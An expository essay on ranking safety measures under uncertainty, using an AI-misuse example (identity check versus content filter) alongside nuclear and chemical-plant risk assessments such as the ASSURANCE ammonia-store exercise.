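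Pairwise dominance often leaves more than one option. In Troffaes's example, four of six bets survive. One of the four pays 2.35 whatever happens. It survives because no single bet beats it at every permitted probability, even though it is not the best bet at any of them. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) also describes a stricter rule, which would reject this bet because it keeps only options that are best under at least one probability function in the set. A developer with many candidate safeguards can therefore expect these rules to shorten the list, but not always to one option.

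Troffaes also assumes that the uncertain quantity does not depend on the decision, which is true of a coin but may not be of attackers. If a filter encourages attackers to recruit helpers and an identity check does not, their number differs between the two options, and the argument that B dominates fails.

### Running both options on the same draws

Most analysts handle uncertain inputs by simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. An analyst comparing two options must decide whether to use each drawn value for both.

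If only the number of attackers is uncertain and the analyst uses each draw for both safeguards, B always leaves half as much harm as A. If the analyst instead draws the number separately for each safeguard, with all values between 20 and 2,000 equally likely on a logarithmic scale, B leaves less harm in only 64% of draws. The ratio of B's harm to A's can then fall anywhere between 0.005 and 50. This added uncertainty comes entirely from comparing the safeguards against different numbers of attackers.

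The full attacker model is more realistic, because the effects of the safeguards are uncertain as well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one value for each input that both options share, such as the number of attackers.
2. Draw a separate value for each option-specific input, such as the effect of the filter.
3. Calculate the harm under both options and record the ratio and the lower of the two.
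4. Repeat many times, then report the distribution of the ratio and the share of draws in which each option wins.

With the standard deviations given earlier (a factor of three for each shared input and a factor of two for each safeguard's effect), the 90% range for harm under A is about $0.2 million to $440 million. The table compares the results when the median estimates are $10 million for A and $5 million for B.

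| | Median of B ÷ A | 90% range of B ÷ A | Share of draws in which B leaves less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs drawn once for both | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 | 76% |
| All inputs drawn separately | 0.5 | 0.002 to 106 | 58% |

The share of draws alone would be a poor summary because it does not show how much worse B is in the draws where it loses. An option that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot may be the wrong choice. Both figures also depend on the ranges the analyst assigned. If the ranges for the safeguards' effects are too narrow, the ranking will look more certain than it is.

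Simulation specialists call the use of the same random draws for several options "common random numbers". *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains that the purpose is to attribute any difference in results to the options and not to chance variation in the conditions. The technique is simple and popular, but researchers have proved only for certain kinds of model that it reduces the variance. For other models, an analyst can check whether it does only by repeating the runs without it.

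Positively correlated errors can make a comparison much more reliable. In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2004) simulated a choice among ten designs whose true averages were spaced one unit apart, with a standard deviation of six units in each run. They divided 500 runs equally among the designs and counted how often the truly best design had the highest average. The best design came first 77.8% of the time when the runs were independent and 99.6% when results for different designs had a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of −0.2, when a good result for one design tended to accompany a bad result for another, this fell slightly to 75.8%.

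Pairing runs helps less when an intervention changes much of what happens in the simulation. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) tested pairing on a model of women at risk of severe bleeding after childbirth. It compared a prevention package that reached 10% or 90% of the women with no package. Pairing reduced the number of simulations needed 38-fold for one coverage level and threefold for the other. The paired runs matched less closely on deaths than on births, especially at 90% coverage, because the package prevents deaths directly.

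Programming mistakes can also destroy the pairing. Many simulations take all their random numbers from one stream, in order. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes what happens in an epidemic model if one extra person becomes infected under one of the policies. Simulating that person's illness uses up some numbers, so every later event gets different numbers than in the other run, even though both runs started from the same seed. The paper proposes tying each random number to the event it decides. A cyberattack model has the same weakness if a safeguard stops an attempt that would otherwise have led to further steps.

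Song and Nelson point out that common random numbers, which give both options the same chance variation, are a technique that an analyst may drop if it does not help, whereas shared input error is a property of the problem. Chance determines which attempts succeed in a particular run. Drawing it separately for each option only makes the average difference less precise, which more runs can correct. The number of attackers is unknown but the same for both safeguards. If the analyst draws it separately for each one, the distribution of the ratio is wrong, and more draws will not correct it.

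### Ordinal optimization

A ranking may be easier to obtain than a total because errors are shared, and also because it requires less information. Engineers have developed this second idea as ordinal optimization, which searches for good designs by their order rather than their exact performance. *Ordinal Optimization*, by Ho, Zhao and Jia, is a book-length account. The chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* introduces the idea with the example of holding a box in each hand. Almost anyone can tell which is heavier, even if the weights are close, but few people can say by how much.

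When designs are compared through repeated simulation runs, the uncertainty in each design's average falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The probability of ranking the designs wrongly falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−βn), where β is a positive constant that depends on the noise and on the gap between the designs. For example, if two designs differ by half the standard deviation of a single run, their averages come out in the wrong order about 13% of the time with 10 runs each. Increasing this to 40 runs each halves the uncertainty in each average but cuts the chance of a wrong order to 1.3%, and with 90 runs each the chance is 0.04%.

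The theorem requires that the runs be independent, that their average approach the true value, and that the true values differ, since no number of runs can rank equal values. Very large results must also be rare enough for a quantity called the moment generating function to be finite. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) likewise links the exponential rate to "light-tailed" distributions, in which extreme values are very rare.

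This last condition matters for risk estimates because the lognormal distribution fails it. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and the errors in the attacker example are lognormal. According to the chapter, analysts can recover the exponential rate by suitably truncating the distribution. But truncation removes extreme values, which the analyst may most need to keep if the harm is a rare catastrophe.

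The assumption about averages is the more serious obstacle. If an analyst could obtain 100 independent, unbiased estimates of the logarithm of harm under each safeguard, each with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the averages would correctly rank two safeguards with a threefold difference in harm over 99.9% of the time. With ten estimates per safeguard, the figure would be about 86%. In practice, an analyst can run a model thousands of times, but every run uses the same assumption about the effect of the filter. He and Song stress that input error persists even with unlimited simulation, unless someone collects better data. More runs therefore make the ranking of the model's outputs more precise, but it may still be the wrong ranking of the safeguards.

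Ho and colleagues extend the idea from random noise to crude models. In one test, the true performance of a design followed a rising line with 500 large ripples on it, and the crude model contained only the line. They drew 1,000 designs at random and used the crude model to select a group that should include a given number of the truly good ones. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the selected group generally met the target in more than 95% of trials. The crude model was still useful because the ripples it left out helped some designs and harmed others all along the line. By contrast, if a model consistently overrates one kind of safeguard, sorting its results would not remove that error.

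Engineers in this field usually settle for a design that is good enough rather than insist on finding the best one. Song and Nelson take a related approach when input data are poor. Their procedure estimates how far each design could be from the best of the others, and returns every design that the data cannot distinguish from the best. A long list can mean that the designs perform almost equally, so the choice between them matters little and can be based on cost. It can also mean that the errors are too large to tell good designs from bad ones, in which case it may be better to collect more data before deciding.

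## When the errors do not cancel

In the attacker example, the ranking depends only on the effects of the two safeguards, because everything else in the model cancels. This assumes that the model contains every pathway that matters, each uncertain input scales both options alike, and attackers don't change their behavior. If a developer uses both safeguards, multiplying their effects also assumes that they fail independently. When one of these assumptions is false, the ranking can be wrong even if every number in the model is right.

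### Missing pathways

Suppose the model covers only attacks that require technical help, and that some customers also use the AI system for simpler fraud, which costs victims U million dollars a year. This fraud is an unmodelled risk, meaning a risk from a pathway that the analysis leaves out. Safeguard A, the identity check, halves it, because it turns away fraudsters as readily as hackers. Safeguard B, the filter, withholds technical help that fraudsters do not need, so it makes no difference to them. The true harm, in millions of dollars a year, is

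under A: 10 + 0.5U

under B: 5 + U

B is better when U is below 10, and A is better when U is above 10. The value at which the ranking reverses, here $10 million, is called the switch point.

Reversing the ranking takes $10 million of fraud, which is half of the $20 million of harm that the model covers. This proportion is more informative than the amount. If a successful attack actually costs a tenth of the analyst's figure, the modelled harm falls to $2 million, and $1 million of fraud is enough to reverse the ranking. The error does not cancel because it multiplies only the modelled part of each estimate, so a mistake about the absolute level can change which safeguard ranks higher.

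An omitted risk that neither safeguard affects cannot reverse their order, but it moves the ratio of the harm they leave towards one. If the omitted risk is $20 million a year, B leaves 83% as much harm as A instead of half as much, and if it is $100 million, B leaves 95% as much. Omitting such a risk also overstates the share of harm that a single safeguard removes. In the model, B removes three-quarters of the harm, but with another $100 million that it cannot affect, it reduces the total from $120 million to $105 million, or by one-eighth.

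Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower-bound estimates remain valuable for comparing interventions, but this holds only if the harm pathways the estimates omit are small or respond to each intervention in much the same way. Otherwise, if safeguard A leaves at least $10 million of harm and safeguard B leaves at least $5 million, either could be better. Several models can agree and still rank the safeguards wrongly if they all omit the same pathway.

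Murray and colleagues sort cybercrime by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 possible combinations. They select a few, partly based on what has been common in the past. They concede that this favours familiar scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI-driven worm, but they expect new scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. If so, the ranking in the example would hold, because the omitted pathway would have to be half as large as the modelled one to change it. A closer ranking could still change. If the filter left $9 million of harm instead of $5 million, $2 million of omitted fraud would put the identity check ahead.

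### Omissions that barely change the total

Nuclear engineers have had far longer than AI researchers to complete their models. Even so, *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an MIT thesis by Zhu (2004), cites Karl Fleming's finding that up to 20% of the events examined in a US programme on accident precursors were missing from existing plant assessments. The thesis shows that which omissions matter depends on how people will use the result.

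Zhu defines an event's risk significance as the percentage by which the estimated total risk changes when the analyst leaves the event out. Its risk change significance is the percentage error that the same omission causes in the estimated effect of a proposed change to the plant. An event with low risk significance can have high risk change significance.

An example in the thesis shows how. A system fails if component 3 fails, if component 4 fails, or if components 1 and 2 fail together. The probabilities of failure are 0.001 each for components 1 and 2, 0.006 for component 3 and 0.008 for component 4. The owner could save money by inspecting component 2 less often, which would make it four times as likely to fail, or by inspecting component 3 less often, which would make it twice as likely to fail. Suppose the analyst leaves component 1 out of the model. In the model, the system then fails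 whenever component 2 fails.

| | Full model | Model without component 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of system failure now | 0.014001 | 0.015 |
| Increase from inspecting component 2 less often | 0.000003 | 0.003 |
| Increase from inspecting component 3 less often | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The omission raises the total by only 7%, but it makes the first saving look a thousand times more dangerous than it is. The faulty model still ranks the two proposals correctly, but it shows the second as only twice as bad as the first, when it is really 2,000 times as bad. An owner using that model might reject a saving that barely reduces safety.

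Zhu also studied a reactor's cooling water system, which has three pumps, two running and one on standby. The proposed change would let a pump stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Accident sequences that included a faulty check valve made up 62% of the estimated frequency of losing the system, yet the valve fault ranked near the bottom for risk change significance. The failure of a second pump while the first was under maintenance ranked highest. Sequences with that event made up only about 0.5% of the frequency, but longer maintenance gives the second pump more time to fail. An analyst working from a list of the largest contributors to the total would therefore have focused on the wrong part of the model.

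In the same study, Zhu left out all common-cause failures of the pumps. The estimated frequency of core damage stayed well within an assumed tolerance of 10%. The estimated effect of the longer maintenance period had only a 26% chance of meeting its tolerance, and that chance rose to 93% when Zhu restored two of the omitted events. But Zhu had set the second tolerance at 0.15%, far tighter than the first, so this result illustrates the method better than it shows the size of the problem, and the four-component system is a more convincing demonstration.

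### Miller's critique of industrial models

Keith Miller, a British safety consultant, believes that such errors have led engineers to choose the wrong protections. *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (Miller, 2018) describes process plants whose designers replaced flanges (bolted pipe joints) with welded joints because the risk model counted leaks per flange. The model did not account for how flanges make safety-critical equipment easier to isolate, inspect and maintain. Welding reduced the calculated risk but, in Miller's view, made the plants less safe. In the terms of the attacker example, welding made an omitted pathway worse.

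Miller traces the problem to the data. Industrial databases link leaks to types of equipment, but almost half of major leaks do not involve the failure of any such item. The leak that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform came from a flange that had not itself failed, but that workers had left with a loosely fitting cover during maintenance. A count of flanges does not measure the quality of maintenance procedures. If only 1% of installations are exposed to brittle fracture, an industry-wide average also understates the danger at those sites by a factor of 100. Because the data do not distinguish between materials, an engineer cannot use them to choose between a tougher steel and a stricter operating procedure.

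Some comparisons depend on little more than a guess about how well a safeguard works. According to Miller, modellers typically assume that fire-fighting systems are 50% effective, without explaining why. An error in that figure would not cancel when an engineer compares such a system with another protection.

From cases like these, Miller concludes that it is a fallacy to expect errors to cancel in comparisons. Miller's example has two options with estimated risks of 5 ± 1 and 4 ± 1. If the errors are independent, the difference can be anything from −1 to 3, a wider range than for either risk alone. If instead both estimates may be too small by the same factor of up to ten, the difference can be anything from 1 to 10, so it is as uncertain as the risks themselves. Both calculations are correct, and the second is a fair objection to cost-benefit analysis, which depends on the absolute difference.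 But in the second case the first option is always riskier, by a ratio of 5 to 4.

Miller adds that the comparison must be less certain than the absolute figures, because different safeguards almost inevitably involve different assumptions. That does not follow if the options share a much larger error, as they do with the threat level in the attacker example. Miller's examples show that errors specific to one option can decide an engineering choice, but they come from one consultant's experience and do not show how often this happens.

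### Uncertainty about who causes the harm

A shared input can affect the options in opposite ways, even in a complete model. Suppose an analyst knows that total harm is $20 million a year, but not how it is split between novices and experts. Safeguard C, which refuses to explain basic steps, prevents 80% of the novices' harm and none of the experts'. Safeguard D, which looks for advanced techniques, prevents 40% of the experts' harm and none of the novices'. If s is the novices' share of the harm, C leaves 20 × (1 − 0.8s) million dollars of harm a year and D leaves 20 × (0.6 + 0.4s) million.

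| Novices' share of the harm | Harm left by C | Harm left by D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16.8 million | $13.6 million |
| 33% | $14.7 million | $14.7 million |
| 60% | $10.4 million | $16.8 million |

The ranking of C and D switches when the share, s, is one-third. A tenfold error in total harm would multiply every figure in the last two columns by ten but would not change this switch point. Uncertainty about the share affects the comparison much more. As the share rises from 20% to 60%, the harm under C falls by $6.4 million and the harm under D rises by $3.2 million, so the difference between them changes by $9.6 million. The comparison is therefore more uncertain than either estimate, even though both use the same value of s.

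An analyst can reduce this problem by modelling each type of attacker separately, as Murray and colleagues do with a five-level scale that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Each of their scenarios has only one type of attacker, so there is no mix to estimate within it. But a developer usually has to choose a safeguard for the whole product, and must therefore decide how much weight to give each scenario.

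The weights may be hardest to set where they most affect the result. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total if a few extreme attacks do most of the damage, because the experts they consult estimate averages. If skilled attackers carry out those extreme attacks, the error makes the estimate of D's value too low but barely changes the estimate of C's value.

### Attackers who react

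The cancellation argument also assumes that attackers would behave the same way under either safeguard. But some will look for an unprotected alternative, such as an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run and alter it.

Suppose a fraction d of the harm the filter prevents reappears through open-weight models, while people turned away by the identity check give up. B then leaves 5 + 15d million dollars of harm a year and does worse than A when d exceeds one-third. If both safeguards displace the same fraction, A leaves 10 + 10d, and B still does better until d reaches one, when neither safeguard reduces harm. Displacement therefore reverses the ranking only if it affects the filter sufficiently more than the identity check.

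Several reports suggest that switching is becoming easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability, with the gap shrinking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that developers generally cannot monitor how anyone uses such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. These findings show that displacement is possible but don't establish how common it is. They also suggest that d is larger for a safeguard that mainly obstructs skilled attackers than for one that discourages casual ones.

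How much displacement matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to reduce. A government that wants fewer victims has to count harm that moves elsewhere, while a company that cares only about crimes committed with its own product can ignore it.

Attackers who stay may change how often they try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but they leave this link out of their calculations. Including it would favour the filter. If cutting the success rate to a quarter also made half of the attackers lose interest, B would leave $2.5 million of harm instead of $5 million. But a gang that needs a certain income and can automate its attempts cheaply may make more of them when fewer succeed. If attempts against the filter rose from 1,000 a year to over 2,000, B would be worse than A.

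Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models represent a single moment, with attack and defence both fixed. Analysts could build reactions into the model, but each one adds inputs to estimate. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, although workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Even a frequently revised model can mislead someone choosing a safeguard for several years, because attackers need time to adapt and the first months of data may show little displacement.

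### Safeguards with a common cause of failure

A developer who uses both the identity check and the filter might estimate their combined effect by multiplying. Half of the attempts get past the identity check and a quarter of otherwise successful attempts get past the filter, so one-eighth should get past both, leaving $2.5 million of harm a year. This estimate is right only if evading one safeguard is independent of evading the other.

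But suppose criminals sell verified accounts together with instructions for evading the filter. If everyone who can evade the filter also has such an account, a quarter of the attempts still succeed and the harm is $5 million, the same as with the filter alone. At the other extreme, the identity check might stop everyone who could have evaded the filter, and the harm would be zero. The developer cannot tell from separate tests of each safeguard where between zero and $5 million the true figure lies.

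A common cause matters more when failures are rarer. If two safeguards each fail on one request in 100, and do so independently, both fail on one request in 10,000. If one request in 1,000 contains a trick that defeats both, they fail together at least ten times as often.

Dependence between errors can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and its developer wants to add a second layer, either another filter that also misses 1% or a team of human reviewers who miss 5%. Tested alone, the second filter is five times better than the reviewers. But if the first filter also misses half of the requests that the second one misses, because both were trained on similar examples, the two filters together miss 0.5%. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, the filter and the reviewers together miss 0.05%, which makes the reviewers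 the better addition.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for training AI systems to behave safely. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that require few resources to apply, in which a model learns from the judgments of people, of another AI system or of a weaker supervisor, were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two other methods complemented each other well. In one, AI systems debate before a human judge, and in the other, engineers adjust a model's internal representations. Dung and Mai assigned only one weakness to both, which is that a model may carry its safety training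 over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai reached these judgments by theoretical analysis and describe them as exploratory. They did not measure how often the methods fail together. Their advice is still sound as a matter of probability, because a less reliable method can deserve priority if its failures have different causes from those of the other methods.

Industrial safety systems have the same weakness. Miller notes that analysts multiply the probabilities that gas detection, shutdown and water sprays will fail, although all three may depend on the same maintenance budget or even the same incompetent technician. If analysts can identify the common cause, they can add it to the model. Murray and colleagues, for example, describe using an attacker's skill as a single input that affects several steps. But nobody can do this for every possible link. Jackson and colleagues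 point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45, which is partly why they recommend keeping the number of inputs small.

### Finding the switch point

These counterexamples show that a ranking can fail, but almost any ranking can fail under some assumption. It is therefore useful to calculate how wrong the assumption has to be before the ranking changes. The analyst writes the harm under each option as a formula containing the doubtful quantity, sets the two formulas equal and solves for the value at which the ranking switches. The analyst then judges whether the true value could plausibly lie beyond that point.

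In the fraud example, the identity check would halve the fraud and the filter would not affect it. The analyst can therefore replace "the model may have missed something" with a specific question, which is whether the fraud costs victims more than half as much as the modelled attacks. Police reports and the developer's own records of misuse can help answer it. If this evidence suggests that the fraud costs between 5% and 20% as much as the attacks, the filter is the better choice, even if total harm is uncertain by a factor of ten. If the plausible range is 20% to 150%, either option could be better, but the analyst knows which figure to investigate.

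The analyst should also ask how costly a mistake would be. With $20 million of modelled harm and $12 million of fraud, the filter leaves $17 million of losses and the identity check leaves $16 million, so choosing the filter costs $1 million a year. With $30 million of fraud, the same choice costs $10 million. The choice hardly matters close to the switch point, so the developer can decide there on price or convenience.

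Testing one doubt at a time can make a ranking look more secure than it is. Suppose that fraud costs $5 million a year and that attackers respond to the filter by making 50% more attempts. Either figure would have to be twice as large to reverse the ranking by itself. Together they raise the harm under the filter to $12.5 million (7.5 + 5), the same as under the identity check (10 + 2.5). An analyst with several serious doubts therefore has to test them together and look for combinations that reverse the ranking.

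Miller would abandon the numbers and rely on a written argument about which accidents are plausible and how well each protection would work against them. Judging whether a switch point is plausible also requires that kind of argument, but the calculation shows what the argument has to establish. A safety engineer has to show only that fraud costs less than half as much as the modelled attacks, not that it costs exactly $4 million a year.

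### Pathways nobody has thought of

Switch-point analysis works for fraud because the analyst can describe fraud. If nobody has imagined a pathway, nobody has evidence about its size or can tell which safeguard would affect it. Zhu's measures have the same limit. They can rank events that an analyst knows about and might leave out by importance, but Zhu explicitly assumes that the assessment already includes all the significant ones.

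Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that probability estimates lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list the outcomes. As a partial remedy, they propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The groups would repeat the process to move more events from unimagined to imagined. They model this on a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

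Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to describe what causes the damage and what might reduce it. These details especially help with comparison, because a ranking depends on which safeguard would have interrupted the events. Adding a bare probability of "some other AI disaster" would raise the estimated total without helping anyone choose between a filter and an identity check. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate the uncertainty, because the groups will never imagine every pathway, however often they meet.

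A developer can consider how broadly each safeguard works. The filter blocks a particular kind of technical help, and the risk model includes the attacks that use that help. The identity check obstructs anyone who wants an account for a bad purpose, including purposes that nobody has listed. When the risk model omits a pathway to harm, the identity check is therefore more likely than the filter to have benefits that the model does not count. This is a reason to prefer the broader safeguard when the modelled difference is small, although how small is a matter of judgment.

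## What happened when several teams assessed the same plant

Separate assessments of the same plant by different analysts show how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it, and whether a ranking depends on this less than a total does. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has coordinated three such exercises. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the eleven teams in the first exercise, held from 1988 to 1990, reached very different results, and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The second, the ASSURANCE project, ran from May 1998 to April 2001 and aimed to find those causes.

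### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Seven teams from six countries assessed a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to each other's questions. They also used the same invented surroundings, weather and population, partly to keep the plant anonymous. But each team chose its own methods and its own sources of data on how often equipment fails.

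Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams looked for hazards in exactly the same way. Every team found the most severe accidents, but each also listed some that others had missed. The teams therefore agreed on eleven accident scenarios for everyone to assess. This made the results comparable but removed one source of disagreement, the choice of which accidents to assess.

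Six of the seven teams calculated how often each accident would happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the teams' figures from two rounds. In the second round, the organisers fixed details such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries a year. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates, in accidents per million years, for the eight scenarios that all six teams assessed.

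| What breaks | First round | Highest ÷ lowest | Second round | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship unloading arm | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 13 to 8,000 | 620 |
| Truck unloading arm | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 59 to 730 | 12 | 0.73 to 14 | 19 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 0.034 to 230 | 6,800 | 0.34 to 15 | 44 |
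| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 0.88 to 90 | 100 | 0.4 to 6 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank | 0.5 to 13 | 26 | 0.4 to 13 | 33 |
| 8-inch feed pipe | 5 to 210 | 42 | 0.18 to 4.6 | 26 |
| Truck tank | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |

Some of the first-round disagreement came from different assumptions about the plant itself. For a ten-inch pipe, which only five teams assessed, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use, and the assumed lengths ranged from 10 to 900 metres. Once all the teams used the same length and hours of use, their estimates were within a factor of six of each other.

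Lauridsen and colleagues say the second-round estimates mostly differed by one to two orders of magnitude. The exception they give is the truck unloading arm, where one team had added its own guesses about mishaps such as a truck moving off while still connected. But in the table, the estimates for the ship unloading arm still differ by a factor of more than 600, and those for the truck tank are further apart than in the first round because one team raised its figure about 600-fold.

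### Whether the teams agreed on the order

Despite these differences, the project's final report found "good consensus on the ranking" among the six teams that calculated frequencies. Its evidence is a list of the scenarios each team considered most and least likely. In the first round, four of the six ranked the ship unloading arm most likely to fail. The report claims the teams all agreed that the truck tank was least likely to fail, but one team had given the ten-inch pipe a lower frequency. In the second round, two teams ranked the refrigerated tank last instead.

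In the published figures for the eight scenarios in the table, two teams picked at random put a pair of scenarios in the same order 76% of the time in the first round, where guessing would give 50%. Without the truck tank, agreement was 68%. In the second round, all six teams ranked the ship unloading arm first, and most of the frequencies were closer together. But overall agreement on the order fell slightly, to 72% of the comparisons in which neither team had a tie.

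The likely reason is that the second round also made the scenarios more alike, since all the pipes now had the same length. The average estimate for the ship unloading arm (the geometric mean, which suits figures this far apart) was 430 accidents per million years, about 100 times higher than for any other scenario. The average for the truck tank was 0.045, about 20 times lower than for any other. The remaining six averages were between 0.9 and 4.3. Among those six scenarios, two teams agreed on which of a pair was more likely only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The teams therefore agreed on the order of scenarios when the gap between them was large, but hardly at all when it was less than a factor of five.

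### Whether the errors cancelled

Some of the disagreement between teams was a consistent difference across their estimates, which cancels out when each team ranks the scenarios. One team gave the highest first-round figure for nine of the eleven scenarios, possibly because it was more pessimistic in general.

Most of the disagreement, however, was specific to particular scenarios. One team considered the ship unloading arm 3,200 times as likely to fail as the truck unloading arm, while another considered it 0.06 times as likely. Across the eight scenarios in the first round, the standard deviation between teams was about a factor of 11 for a single frequency and about 15 for the ratio of two frequencies. In the second round these fell to about 8 and 11. The correlation between a team's deviations on different scenarios was about 0.35 in the first round and 0.28 in the second. Both are well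 below 0.5, the level above which a ratio is more certain than the figures it compares.

The teams' ratios were thus less reliable than their absolute frequencies. The extremes of the ranking held up because the scenarios' first-round averages spanned a factor of about 12,000. This calculation can detect only errors on which the teams differed, so it would miss an overestimate that all six shared.

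The ranking also covered only likelihood. To estimate severity, the teams calculated how far ammonia would spread at a concentration that kills about 1% of people within half an hour. Five teams did this for ruptures of both a ship tank and a pressurised tank, in the same unfavourable weather. Three found that the ship's ammonia would reach further, and two found the opposite. One team's distances were 10,000 metres for the ship and 705 metres for the pressurised tank, while another's were 65 metres and 820 metres. Analysts knew little about how ammonia behaves on water, and the teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

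The six teams did agree on one absolute judgment, that the plant, with its invented population, exceeded the Dutch limit on accidents that kill many people. For accidents with a frequency of one in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 deaths and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. They agreed despite this hundredfold range because even the lowest estimate was twice the limit.

### The team that counted barriers

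The seventh team used a deterministic method, which does not calculate frequencies. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, and treated an accident that needed more failures as less likely.

Counting barriers reversed both ends of the ranking. The team ranked a rupture of the ship unloading arm among the least likely accidents because it counted four barriers against one. It ranked an accident with the truck tank among the most likely because it counted only one or two barriers. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that the method ignores how strong the barriers are. Their objection is sound, since four weak barriers can be easier to defeat than one strong one. But it does not show that the six other teams had the right order, which would require records of how often such accidents happen.

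### Agreement and accuracy

The six teams' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked from independent information. Two teams gave the same frequency for the ship unloading arm, 480 per million years, because both multiplied eight deliveries a year by a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per delivery. In the second round, three of the six gave the same figure for the 8-inch feed pipe. If a shared failure rate is wrong for this plant, every team that uses it makes the same mistake, and comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

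Readers also can't rely on each team to state its own uncertainty correctly. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates.

The third European exercise shows how experts can overlook an assumption they all accept. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, asked experts from central and eastern European countries to review one existing risk study of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. Most of the experts came from the authorities that inspect such plants. In the study, two accidents made up 99.8% of the risk: a collision that ruptured a rail tank wagon and a leak at a pipe joint.

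The reviewers changed the inputs they disagreed with and recalculated the risk, all using the same software. Their totals differed considerably. On average they still found the same two accidents by far the most important, but they disagreed about the rest. The original study had put the chance of a wagon rupturing while staff changed wagons at one in 10 billion a year, and four reviewers used figures between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. The reviewers' agreement about the top two accidents is weak evidence, since they all started from the original study, which had already ranked those two first.

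The reviewers paid little attention to the assumption that staff would stop a leak within 20 minutes. When Fabbri and colleagues tried 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the result was much more sensitive to the stopping time than to other inputs the group had debated at length. With these longer times, the leak, which the study had treated as a danger only inside the plant, could become a serious danger outside it.

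### The review by Rae, Alexander and McDermid

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, used all three exercises in a review of whether quantitative risk assessment is fit for its purpose. They separated three claims:

- The estimate of total risk is accurate enough for people to make correct decisions with it.
- Quantifying the risk improves safety more than similar work without numbers.
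- Quantifying the risk has some benefit, but no more than other methods.

They rejected the first claim, arguing that a method cannot be accurate unless different people who use it get similar results. In the European exercises, results for the same event differed by as much as six orders of magnitude, and differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common. They found no studies that contradicted this. When teams disagree this much, at least some of their results must be inaccurate, although agreement would not have proved the results accurate.

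Rae and colleagues add that the teams had common data. In ASSURANCE, the teams shared plant documents but not failure rates, and the largest gap in the frequency tables is a little over four orders of magnitude. Stricter rules about data would therefore probably reduce the disagreement, but they would not make the estimates precise enough for some uses. In one of the review's examples, an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8, so an error of just 0.2 could hide a breach of the limit.

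Rae and colleagues consider the second claim plausible but untested. They cite Apostolakis's argument that quantification helps engineers set priorities and shows where knowledge is lacking, and they note that several assessments with very different totals could each reveal something useful about a plant. Practitioners believe the numbers help them, but Rae and colleagues found no controlled comparison with similar work done without numbers.

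The review lists "selecting between competing designs" both among the uses that depend on the first claim, which it rejects, and among those that depend on the second. Which claim applies depends on who assesses the designs. If separate contractors assess them, a thousandfold difference between contractors can hide any difference between the designs. If one team assesses both with the same data, only errors specific to each design can change the ranking, but in ASSURANCE such errors made up the larger part of the total error. Two designs for the same plant should share more inputs than a pipe and a ship's tank do, so their errors may well be more closely correlated, but the exercises did not measure this.

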